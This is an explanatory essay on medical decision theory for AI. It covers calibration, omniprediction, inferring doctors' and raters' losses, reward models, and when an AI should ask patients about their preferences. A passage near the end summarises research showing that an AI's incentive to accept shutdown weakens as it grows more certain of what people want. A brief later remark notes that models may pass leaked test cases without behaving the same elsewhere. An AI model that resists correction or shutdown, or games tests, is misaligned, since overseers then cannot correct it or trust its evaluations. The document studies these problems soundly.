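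Someone still has to decide whether the AI's probabilities are good enough to use. Whether developers need to test it on 500 patients or 50,000 depends on how bad its errors would be. Reporting a 6% probability as 4% would rarely matter for a harmless rash, but it could lead a doctor with a 5% treatment threshold to leave a clot untreated. Rudner's conclusion therefore holds for the decision to release an AI, even if it doesn't hold for each probability the AI reports.

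### Choices made before the AI reports a number

Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. One of her examples is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver at different times disagreed about how many showed tumours. Someone who counts borderline slides as cancer is less likely to overlook a danger but more likely to prompt needless regulation. A probability calculated from these counts still depends on how the borderline slides were classified.

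People who build a diagnostic AI face the same choice when they label its training data. Suppose 1,000 moles look alike to the AI. Every pathologist would call 80 of them melanoma, and pathologists would disagree about another 40. If the developers count the disputed moles as melanoma, the AI will report a 12% chance of melanoma for each mole. If they don't, it will report 8%. The AI is perfectly calibrated either way, but a patient with a threshold of 10% would have the mole removed in the first case and keep it in the second.

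A defender of Jeffrey could say that the AI should report both figures, an 8% chance of clear melanoma and a 4% chance of a disputed case. This works well when developers know about a disagreement and have recorded it. It doesn't work if only one pathologist read each slide, or if nobody questioned the boundary of the disease (the problem behind much overdiagnosis).

Labels can also reflect how bad a doctor considers each kind of error. Göndöcs and Dörfler found that dermatologists working without AI don't distinguish their prediction from their final judgement. Suppose a cautious dermatologist writes "melanoma" whenever the chance is above 15%. An AI trained to predict that verdict would report that a mole with a 20% chance of being melanoma is almost certainly melanoma. A biopsy result would be a better label, but doctors don't biopsy moles they consider harmless.

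An AI usually makes larger errors for kinds of patient that are rare in its training data, so developers also have to decide how much to spend on finding more such patients.

An AI that talks to patients must also choose what to mention, since it can't list every possible cause of chest pain. If the chance of a tear in the main artery is 0.5%, leaving it out makes sense only if failing to mention a real tear is less than 199 times as bad as mentioning one the patient doesn't have.

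Reporting probabilities is still worthwhile. In the mole example, the developers' choice of labels changes the decision only for patients with thresholds between 8% and 12%. A yes-or-no answer with a fixed cut-off would impose one threshold on every patient.

### One forecast for many losses

Everything so far assumes that the AI's probabilities are true, given what it knows about the patient. Gopalan and colleagues note that learning the true probabilities from data is impossible in general. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, show that to serve every possible loss about as well as the true probabilities would, an AI's own probabilities must be close to them on average. If we know only that risk changes smoothly with ten measurements of the patient, halving the error in the AI's probabilities can take data from about 4,000 times as many patients.

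Computer scientists have therefore looked for weaker guarantees that an imperfect forecast can meet. The three main ones apply to users who treat the stated probability as true and choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

| | What it promises | Losses it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-calibration | Users do almost as well as if they had known only how common the disease is | All bounded losses (no error is infinitely bad) | A very easy standard to meet |
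| Decision calibration | Users can't do better by acting on someone else's loss, and can predict their own average loss | All bounded losses with a limited number of actions | An uninformative forecast can pass |
| Omniprediction | Users do almost as well as with the best rule in a chosen class | Varies, but often all bounded proper losses | Only as good as the chosen class |

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a forecast with a good Brier score leads to worse decisions than knowing only how common the disease is. In a medical version, half of 1,000 patients are sick. A program declares each patient certainly sick or certainly healthy and is right 80% of the time in both groups. Its Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. But if a needless treatment counts as a loss of 1 and a missed case as a loss of 9, the program's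 100 needless treatments and 100 missed cases add up to a loss of 1,000. A doctor who knew only that half the patients were sick would treat everyone, for a loss of 500.

A forecaster with low U-calibration error never does much worse than that doctor, whatever the user's loss. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that ordinary calibration is enough to ensure this but isn't required. They also give a method whose total extra loss grows with the square root of the number of patients, so the extra loss per patient halves each time the number of patients quadruples. No method can guarantee that calibration error shrinks this fast.

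*Dirichlet Follow-the-Leader Closes the Gap in Simultaneous Multiclass U-Calibration* (Dewasurendra, 2026) considers forecasts with several outcomes, such as a list of possible diagnoses. Its method matches the best possible rate for these forecasts, which earlier work had already reached, and its total extra loss grows far more slowly for losses that change smoothly with the forecast, such as the Brier score. With four diagnoses and 10,000 patients, the average extra loss is at most 0.08 per patient, on a scale from −1 to 1. The method makes random forecasts, and the guarantee is an average over them for each loss taken separately, so a single run may not serve all users at once.

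**Decision calibration.** When a forecast covers several diseases, the data needed to check that every combination of probabilities is calibrated can grow exponentially with the number of diseases. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, avoid this by considering only users who choose between a limited number of actions. They tested the idea on a neural network that sorted pictures of skin lesions into seven categories with about 90% accuracy. When a hypothetical hospital used the network's probabilities to decide whom to treat, its actual loss was generally much greater than the loss it expected from those probabilities. After recalibration, the actual and expected losses almost matched.

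Across 500 randomly generated losses, recalibration also made the expected loss more accurate but improved decisions only slightly. A hospital would mainly gain a better estimate of how much harm to expect. Zhao and colleagues warn that the guarantee applies to a hospital's patients on average, not to each patient. A program could meet it by giving every patient the same average probabilities.

The guarantee also assumes that the loss doesn't depend on the patient's characteristics, but in medicine it often does. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 patients a 6% chance of a clot. Half have had a bleeding ulcer and have a true risk of 10%, and the other half have a true risk of 2%, so the 6% is perfectly calibrated. The ratios used earlier, 10 for patients with an ulcer and 20 for the rest, give thresholds of 9.1% and 4.8%. A doctor who relies on the 6% therefore makes the wrong decision for all 1,000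 patients, withholding the drug from the ulcer patients, who should have it, and giving it to the others, who shouldn't.

**Omniprediction.** Gopalan and colleagues' method would prevent these mistakes because it requires multicalibration, which means calibration within many groups. These could include patients with a history of ulcers. The method works only for groups that someone can identify from the record. Patients who dread a clot because a relative died of one may be at higher risk. If they are, and nobody recorded the death, the 6% estimate will be too low for them.

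To define omniprediction, choose a class of simpler rules as a benchmark, such as every scoring system that adds up points for ten symptoms. The best scoring system for someone who fears a missed clot may differ from the best one for someone who fears bleeding. An omnipredictor must come close to both with a single set of probabilities. For every loss on a list,

average loss from acting on the AI's probabilities ≤ average loss of the best rule in the class + ε

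where ε is a small allowance for error. Gopalan and colleagues showed how to achieve this for convex losses, in which each further step away from the right action costs at least as much as the last.

Making predictions that work for many losses used to take a lot of data. In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) note that the number of cases one earlier method needed grew as 1/ε¹⁰, where ε is the allowed error. Halving ε therefore took 1,024 times as much data, compared with four times as much for a single loss. They show that predictions for all bounded proper losses, which include those for every choice between treating and not treating, need hardly more data than predictions for one.

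Their method's predictions are partly random, so two identical patients could get different probabilities. Noarov and Roth (2026) remove the randomness without needing substantially more data in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*. Gibbs and Tibshirani had already done so for proper losses.

These results assume that future patients resemble those in the training data. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) drops that assumption and lets patients arrive one at a time in any pattern. It proves that no forecaster can then guarantee good results for all bounded proper losses, even against a benchmark of only two simple rules. For some sequence of patients and some loss, the average extra loss stays at or above one twelfth of the maximum, however many patients the forecaster has seen.

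The guarantee fails when losses jump at a threshold, as they do in a choice between treating and not treating, and the threshold could be any number. It holds again if users name a finite list of losses in advance, such as one for a threshold at each whole percentage point. This is little burden for doctors, since few of them would distinguish a threshold of 5% from one of 5.01%. But the forecaster then needs to know something about its users' losses.

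### Can a hospital check the guarantee?

A hospital might want to know how much any user could lose by trusting an AI's probabilities. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the hospital can't learn this from a sample if users act on the exact numbers. When every patient gets a slightly different probability, someone looking back can always say that a patient given 41.37% who turned out to be sick should have been given 100%. Even a perfectly calibrated AI looks bad by this standard, however large the sample.

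Their solution is for users to round the probabilities before acting on them. In a simple version, the number of steps is about the cube root of the number of test patients. With 1,000 patients there are roughly ten steps, and the woman's 6% would round down to zero. With a million patients, the steps are about one percentage point wide, which is precise enough for her decision. Bairaktari and colleagues also propose a measure that makes better use of the same sample.

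*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) instead limits how people may reinterpret the probabilities, for example by requiring that a patient with a higher stated risk than another never ends up with a lower one. Hospitals can then check the AI with a reasonable amount of data. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method that follows this rule, does nearly as well as the best order-preserving adjustment for every proper loss at once.

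### What people do with a probability

A probability is useful only if it concerns something the patient cares about. The man with prostate cancer has three options and may care about spread, impotence, incontinence and bowel damage. He needs the chance of each of these four outcomes under each option, which makes 12 probabilities. If he thinks having both impotence and incontinence would be worse than the sum of the two, he also needs probabilities for combinations of outcomes, up to 45 probabilities in all. Someone has to choose which options and outcomes to include. An AI that reports only the chance of cancer leaves out nearly all the information he needs.

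The person given a probability also has to understand it. In *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what that forecast means. New York was the only city where most people chose the intended meaning, that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. Others thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. The woman with chest pain could similarly misread a 6% chance of a clot. Telling her that "six of every 100 patients like you have a clot" would help.

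Specialists can misuse probabilities as well. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's probabilities and found that their diagnoses did not improve on average. The radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the two opinions as independent evidence, although both were based on the same X-ray.

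People use probabilities better when the losses are clear. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc asked volunteers to decide whether to pay for salting roads before a cold night. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only the forecast temperature. But the volunteers also knew what salting would cost and how large the penalty for an icy road would be. A patient weighing the risk of a clot against the risk of a bleed has no such figures for how bad each would be.

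Many patients don't want to weigh the options themselves. *Not All Patients Want to Participate in Decision Making* (Levinson, Kao and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 2,765 American adults. Nearly all (96%) wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinion, but 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. For these patients, a doctor or an AI has to combine the probabilities with a loss to make a recommendation. If the patient hasn't stated a loss, the adviser has to infer it.

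## Learning a loss that nobody has stated

Few doctors or patients have ever said how much worse a missed clot is than a needless anticoagulant. But doctors decide whether to treat possible clots every day, and an AI could use a method called inverse decision theory to work backwards from those decisions to the loss that best explains them. The method's inventors applied it to doctors who choose a treatment after a few yes-or-no tests. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) worked out when the method succeeds and how many decisions it needs.

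### What five decisions reveal

A doctor who minimises expected loss treats whenever the probability of disease reaches the treatment threshold, so each decision narrows the range of possible thresholds.

In the table, an invented doctor sees five patients in turn and decides whether to give each one an anticoagulant. The observer knows each patient's true chance of a clot.

| Chance of a clot | Decision | Range left for the threshold | Range left for the cost ratio |
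|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Treat | 0–40% | 1.5 or more |
| 1% | Wait | 1–40% | 1.5–99 |
| 12% | Treat | 1–12% | 7.3–99 |
| 4% | Wait | 4–12% | 7.3–24 |
| 7% | Treat | 4–7% | 13–24 |

Decisions about patients near the doctor's threshold reveal the most about where it lies. A sixth patient with a 90% chance of a clot would add nothing, because a doctor with any threshold between 4% and 7% would treat that patient. A patient with a 5.5% chance would halve the range whatever the doctor did. If this doctor also started the anticoagulant for the woman with a 6% chance, the threshold must be between 4% and 6%, and the cost ratio between about 16 and 24.

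### How many decisions it takes

Suppose an observer wants an estimate within ε of the true threshold, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a doctor who always minimises expected loss, Laidlaw and Russell prove that this many decisions are enough:

m = ln(2/δ) / (d × ε)

Here d measures how common close calls are. At least a share d × ε of patients must have a probability within ε above the threshold, and the same share within ε below it.

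The observer needs 369 decisions for an estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence if patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If half the patients have a probability below 10%, spread evenly over that range, 74 decisions are enough. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can reduce the number needed in every case by more than a constant factor.

If every case is clear-cut, no number of decisions is enough to learn someone's preferences. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test for a dangerous disease came back negative, so we can't learn from that decision how anyone weighs freedom against public health. We can learn something about this from the decision about a traveller with symptoms and no test result. Uncertainty therefore makes it possible to learn preferences, although researchers had expected it to make learning them harder.

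An emergency department can supply 74 decisions about possible clots fairly quickly, but a patient may face only one or two in a lifetime. The method can therefore recover a doctor's loss but rarely a patient's, even though the patient's is the one that ought to matter.

Doctors also make systematic mistakes. Suppose half of a doctor's patients have a swollen leg and a 14% chance of a clot, and the other half have normal legs and a 2% chance. The doctor never looks at the legs, so he estimates an 8% chance for everyone and treats them all. An observer who uses the full record sees him treating patients with a 2% chance, and infers that he considers a missed clot at least 49 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. An observer who knows he ignores the legs can use the 8% instead, and infers only that he considers it at least 11.5 times as bad.

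Laidlaw and Russell show that the second observer needs no more decisions than with a perfect doctor. Learning the loss is harder if the observer doesn't know which information the doctor ignores. Halving the error can then take four times as many decisions instead of twice as many, and without a further technical condition the loss may be impossible to recover. If we know only that a doctor's decisions are nearly as good as possible, even unlimited data can't determine the loss exactly.

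Real doctors are inconsistent too. If the doctor in the table declined to treat a patient with a 9% chance, no threshold would fit all the decisions. The doctor may have slipped, or may have weighed the errors differently that night. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, model both kinds of variation and report a range of plausible weights instead of a single best guess. In their simulations, the range contained the true weights about as often as it should and narrowed with more decisions. An AI that acts on an inferred loss needs a range like this because it may have to decide whether to ask.

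The tests a doctor orders are also evidence of the doctor's priorities. In *Inverse Active Sensing*, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020) use them to infer how much weight someone puts on a correct diagnosis, on reaching it before the patient gets worse, and on the cost of each test. A simple case is the earlier estimate that doctors who stop looking for a clot when its probability is below 1.8% treat a scan as about a quarter as bad as a needless anticoagulant. Jarrett and van der Schaar hope such methods will reveal doctors' hidden priorities, such as earning fees from the tests they order. Laidlaw and Russell similarly suggest comparing a doctor's thresholds for patients with and without insurance.

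### Fear of a miss, or a wrong probability?

All of this assumes the doctor and the observer agree about the probabilities. Suppose a doctor is exactly undecided about giving an anticoagulant to patients whose true chance of a clot is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The doctor may think a missed clot is 19 times as bad as a needless anticoagulant, or may think the two errors are equally bad but overestimate the odds 19-fold, and so believe the chance is 50%.

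If a doctor overestimates the odds k-fold and has a cost ratio of r, the doctor treats whenever

true odds × k × r > 1

The decisions reveal only the product k × r. A 19-fold overestimate is plausible, since the clinicians whom Morgan and colleagues surveyed typically overstated the odds of breast cancer after a positive mammogram by a factor of 10 to 32.

An AI that inferred a cost ratio of 19 and combined it with accurate probabilities would go on treating patients at 5%. If the doctor had only misjudged the odds, the AI would preserve a mistake that the doctor would want to correct.

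Economists face the same problem when they infer beliefs from bets. A woman might bet on her husband's recovery because she expects it, or because the money would mean nothing to her if he died. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) proposes a new method, but acknowledges that both it and the standard one need an assumption that nobody can test.

One could tell the doctor the true probability and see whether they still treat. A doctor who still treats at 5% probably does fear missed clots that much. But the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave too little weight to an AI's probabilities, so a doctor who keeps treating may not believe the number.

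Researchers can ask a language model for the probability and the decision separately. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* with four models that newer ones have since overtaken. The cases concerned structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in young children. The model gave the probability of disease in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

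The researchers then calculated which losses for a false alarm, a miss and a deferral best explained the decisions. To allow for inconsistency, they assumed the chance of each action is proportional to e^(−expected loss), so a model usually picks the best action. They also asked each model to state its own losses. The table shows how often each set of losses, combined with the relevant probabilities, implied the decision the model had made.

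| Model | Losses the model stated | Losses inferred from decisions | Inferred, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The inferred losses had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they were then tested on. Some models also deferred almost every time. A tiny loss for deferring explains that behavior, but it gives little information about the models' losses for misses and false alarms. Still, the models described their own losses poorly. The losses that GPT-5 stated with minimal reasoning matched a quarter of the decisions, while guessing at random among the three possible actions would match a third.

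Telling a model which losses to use usually moved the inferred losses in the right direction, but they often stopped short of the target or went past it. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

Putting a probability in the prompt also changed the inferred losses, since the models deferred less, as if deferring had become worse. Correcting a language model's probabilities may therefore also change its values, even when the aim is to leave them alone.

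### Skill and caution

Doctors who treat or diagnose more patients than their colleagues do may be more afraid of missing something, or worse at telling who is sick. Suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 chest X-rays, and 100 of the patients have pneumonia. Both think a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm, so they diagnose pneumonia when its probability is above 12.5%.

The skilled radiologist can pick out 100 X-rays that each have an 80% chance of pneumonia. The less skilled one can only narrow the search to 300 X-rays that each have a 25% chance. In both cases the remaining X-rays are below the threshold.

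| | Skilled | Less skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with pneumonia | 100 | 300 |
| False alarms | 20 | 225 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 25 |
| Total loss | 160 | 400 |

An observer who assumed equal skill would conclude that the second radiologist minds a miss far more than the first does, although their losses are identical. If a hospital then told both to diagnose no more than 100 patients, the less skilled radiologist would have to choose 100 of the 300 X-rays more or less at random, and would find 25 cases, miss 75 and raise 75 false alarms. The total loss would rise from 400 to 600.

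Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) found a way to separate skill from preference in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*. They used more than four million chest X-rays from hospitals for American veterans, where chance largely determined which radiologist read which X-ray, so radiologists at the same hospital saw similar patients. Those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases, the opposite of what we would expect if radiologists differed only in how much they feared a miss.

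A radiologist's skill determines their ROC curve, and their preference determines the point on it. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimated that radiologists consider a miss about seven times as bad as a false alarm, and that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in their decisions. They also concluded that training would do more good than a uniform guideline on when to diagnose. An earlier study, *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, had attributed differences in scanning rates to how much patients stood to benefit and how willing each doctor was to test. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu note that this study assumed doctors were equally skilled.

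*Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* shows a similar pattern in a much smaller study of six examiners who looked for cancer in scans of a salivary gland. It measured skill by d′, the distance between an examiner's typical impressions of malignant and benign tumours, in units of the spread of those impressions. The best examiner scored 2.52 and the two weakest scored 0.97 and 0.83. Only those two leaned towards calling a tumour malignant. With six people this could be chance, but it is what we would expect if less certain examiners protect patients by calling more tumours malignant.

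The inferred cost ratio is safer for an AI that learns from doctors to use once someone has removed the effect of the doctors' skill. But it is still the doctors' ratio, and it includes whatever else influences their decisions.

### What copying doctors also copies

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared an algorithm with judges who decide which defendants must await trial in jail. In a simulation, the algorithm could have cut the jail population by 42% without increasing crime. But judges may care about things that the algorithm doesn't predict, such as racial inequity, or violent crimes in particular. The published version (2018) calls the resulting error in the comparison "omitted-payoff bias". A judge who seems to predict badly may also be pursuing aims that the researchers didn't measure.

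The researchers answered the objection by checking some of those other aims, and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while jailing a smaller percentage of African Americans and Hispanics. That is a good answer for any aim that people can name and measure.

Doctors weigh many things that are hard to measure. Suppose the medical records leave out bleeding ulcers. A doctor treats most patients at a 6% chance of a clot but leaves some untreated at 8% because they had an ulcer last month. Those decisions would look like mistakes if we judged them by an algorithm that predicts clots better than the doctor does, and an observer who tried to infer the doctor's threshold from the records would find it inconsistent.

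This is a reason to imitate doctors. An AI that copied their decisions closely enough might pick up concerns that nobody had thought to write down. But it would pick up all of them, including the fear of being sued. The doctor who feared a lawsuit recommended a biopsy to the woman with the breast lump at 2.5%, which implies a cost ratio of 39. Her preferences accounted for 19 of that and the doctor's fear for the other 20, but the decisions alone don't reveal this split.

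Comparing doctors under different liability rules could help. If similar doctors used a threshold of 5% where patients couldn't sue, the difference would estimate the effect of lawsuits. But embarrassment can also make doctors cautious, even where patients can't sue. Pathfinder is a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes. An early evaluation of it, *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, took its utilities from the project's own expert. The paper reports that his initial preferences differed significantly from a typical patient's, and it mentions the professional embarrassment that experts suffer when they are wrong. It suggests asking a clinician who better understands what patients want.

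Doctors can also fall short of their own standards. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, on the same family of programs, criticizes traditional expert systems because they "faithfully reproduce the errors of experts". Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) make a related point about machine learning in *The Inversion Problem*. An algorithm trained on a radiologist's readings predicts what the radiologist will say in the moment, but we want the judgement the radiologist would reach on reflection. The readings a radiologist makes when tired are poor evidence of what that radiologist values.

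### Learning from raters

Developers of language models often get preferences from a different source. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score, r, such that

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. This is inverse decision theory applied to opinions about answers, and it recovers the raters' loss. The raters, who may be contractors or physicians, don't face the risks of the biopsy or the clot themselves, and they judge an answer before anyone knows how the patient fared. A physician who practises defensively may well prefer the answer that recommends another scan.

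Averaging also loses information. Suppose 100 raters compare "treat" with "wait" for a patient with a 6% chance of a clot. Sixty have a treatment threshold of 3% and prefer to treat, and forty have a threshold of 15% and prefer to wait. The reward model learns to score "treat" higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A language model that picks the higher-scoring answer then recommends treatment to everyone, including the 40% who would rather wait.

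The reward model would have learned the same 0.41 if all 100 raters had been nearly indifferent and each had leaned slightly towards treatment, so the score alone doesn't show whether people were indifferent or firmly divided. The AI's recommendation hardly matters if they were indifferent, but it matters a great deal if they disagreed firmly, and in that case the AI should ask the patient.

A comparison also doesn't record how strongly anyone feels. If being overruled is a loss of 1 to each of the sixty who prefer treating everyone and a loss of 5 to each of the forty who prefer waiting, treating everyone has a total loss of 200 and waiting has a total loss of 60. Treating everyone still wins, because more people prefer it.

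Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a general version of this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. When raters differ in ways that the reward model's input doesn't include, standard training combines their views by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. They propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of one, so that developers could take a wide range as a sign that people disagree.

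### Acting while uncertain about the loss

Inverse decision theory and reward models both usually end with one estimated loss, which the AI then optimises as if it were correct. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) proposed an alternative, now called an assistance game, in which a person and a machine work toward the same outcome but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with probabilities for what the person might want, updates them as the person acts, and can help, wait or ask.

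The person's behaviour changes too. A doctor treats patients as usual when a machine is merely watching, but someone who wants the machine to learn can volunteer informative cases. If the woman with chest pain said she would take the drug at 5% but not at 3%, an AI would learn more from that sentence than from years of her medical records.

A machine that is unsure of the loss also has a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a model of a robot that can let a person switch it off. If the person stops the robot only when its plan is bad, the robot does better by allowing it. This incentive weakens as the robot becomes more certain of what the person wants, or the person makes more mistakes. For example, an AI that was sure of a patient's cost ratio would learn nothing about it from her objection.

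For years these games were too hard to solve except in toy problems. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant called AssistanceZero to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without knowing which house they had in mind. People needed fewer actions to finish with its help. This is progress on the computation, but a Minecraft player soon makes the goal clear and misplaced blocks are easy to remove, while a patient may reveal her loss only once, in a decision that nobody can undo.

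The machine still has to assume how people's behaviour reflects what they want, so it can mistake a misjudged probability for a strong preference. And if its list of possible losses leaves out the true one, more evidence can still make it confident in a wrong one.

### When is a question worth asking?

An AI that is unsure of the loss can decide whether to ask by comparing expected losses. Suppose the woman's chance of a clot is 6%, and her cost ratio is equally likely to be 9 or 19. In units of one needless anticoagulant, the expected losses are:

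| Cost ratio | Wait | Treat | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.54 | 0.94 | Wait |
| 19 | 1.14 | 0.94 | Treat |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.94 | Wait |

Without asking, the AI should recommend waiting, with an expected loss of 0.84. If it asks and she answers accurately, it recommends waiting half the time and treating half the time, with an expected loss of (0.54 + 0.94)/2 = 0.74. Asking therefore lowers the expected loss by 0.10, a tenth of the loss from a needless anticoagulant. If the delay and bother of asking are less bad than that, the AI should ask.

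In general,

value of asking = lowest average loss without the answer − average of the lowest losses given each answer

If the same action is best under every plausible answer, the two terms are equal and the value is zero. So a question is worth asking, and a medical test worth doing, only if some plausible answer or result would change the advice.

The two ratios correspond to thresholds of 10% and 5%. Under either threshold, the woman should wait if her chance of a clot is 3% and have the drug if it is 30%. The question has value only when her chance is between 5% and 10%. Its value is highest, at 0.17, when the chance is about 6.7%, where the AI would otherwise be undecided.

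Averaging the losses this way assumes that a needless anticoagulant is equally bad for a woman with either ratio. If we instead assume that a missed clot is equally bad, waiting is the better default up to a 7.6% chance of a clot, rather than 6.7%. We can't tell from past decisions which assumption is right, because they reveal only ratios. On either assumption, the question can change the advice only when the chance is between 5% and 10%.

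The woman's answer also has to be reliable enough. If there is an 80% chance that it identifies her true ratio, the value of asking falls from 0.10 to 0.04. If the chance is below two-thirds, the doctor should wait whatever she says, so asking has no value. This is a serious limit, because the standard gamble and the time trade-off can put the same honest person on opposite sides of a threshold. It may be better to ask a plain question about the choice at hand, such as whether she would take a drug that benefits six of every 100 people like her who take it.

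The same formula applies to questions of fact. Asking whether she has had a bleeding ulcer could lower her cost ratio from 20 to 10, and she is much more likely to know the answer.

### Defaults, labels and predictions

When asking patients is impractical, the AI needs a default, and the one with the lowest average loss is a sensible choice. It adds no loss when everyone's threshold lies on the same side of the probability. But for 1,000 women in the example, recommending that all of them wait adds a loss equal to that of giving 100 women anticoagulants needlessly, compared with asking each of them. That loss falls entirely on the 500 who would have wanted the drug.

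The main objection to defaults is that these women may never learn that someone chose for them. A hospital could reveal the default by adding a sentence to its advice, saying, for instance, that someone who especially fears a clot could reasonably take the drug. This takes less effort than a full interview and gives women who have that fear a reason to speak up.

Published labels would show a whole model's default values. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, by Goldberg and colleagues, proposes these as "Values In the Model" labels. The proposal came from RAISE, a project on responsible AI in healthcare whose 2025 conference brought together clinicians, lawyers, patient advocates and people from technology companies (HMS Center for Bioethics, 2025). A label might disclose, for example, that a tool favours saving money, the patient's autonomy or aggressive treatment, which are possibilities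 raised in the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*

A label could help a hospital choose between models. The main objection is that a model may not have one stable set of values. Basu found that GPT-5.2's default advice scored 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case, and concluded that labels would have to be specific to each field of medicine. Basu tested only one case in each field, so even those labels may be too coarse. Yamin and colleagues changed the losses that a model acted on just by adding a probability to the prompt, so a label based on tests with one hospital's instructions might be wrong under another's.

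Developers also can't fill in the label by asking the model, because the models described their own losses so badly. Someone has to keep testing what each model chooses. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* warns that popular test cases tend to end up in the training data of later models, which could then do well on the test without behaving the same way elsewhere. It suggests refreshing the cases and logging what models recommend in practice.

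Even a perfect label describes only the model, so the patient's own loss is still unknown. A preference predictor is meant to estimate that loss. Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. It would be a language model that learns from the patient's own writing, records and past choices. The usual alternative is to ask a relative, who is often wrong about what the patient wants.

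The usual objection is that predicting a patient's choice, even correctly, doesn't respect their autonomy the way asking them does. That objection carries less weight when the patient is unconscious. The predictor's training data is a bigger worry. Susan had her breast removed because her surgeon insisted. A predictor trained on choices like hers would infer that 78-year-old women with heart failure want surgery. It would then recommend surgery for the next such patient, and the data would appear to show that she would agree.

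For patients who can answer, a predictor could help the AI decide whom to ask. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that the woman's cost ratio is 9. If that figure is accurate, the value of asking falls from 0.10 to 0.02, so the AI would probably advise her to wait without asking. If it instead gives a 90% chance that her ratio is 19, the value falls to 0.04. But an overconfident predictor would stop the AI from asking the patients whose ratios the predictor had got wrong. A hospital could guard against this by asking some patients at random and comparing their answers with the predictions.
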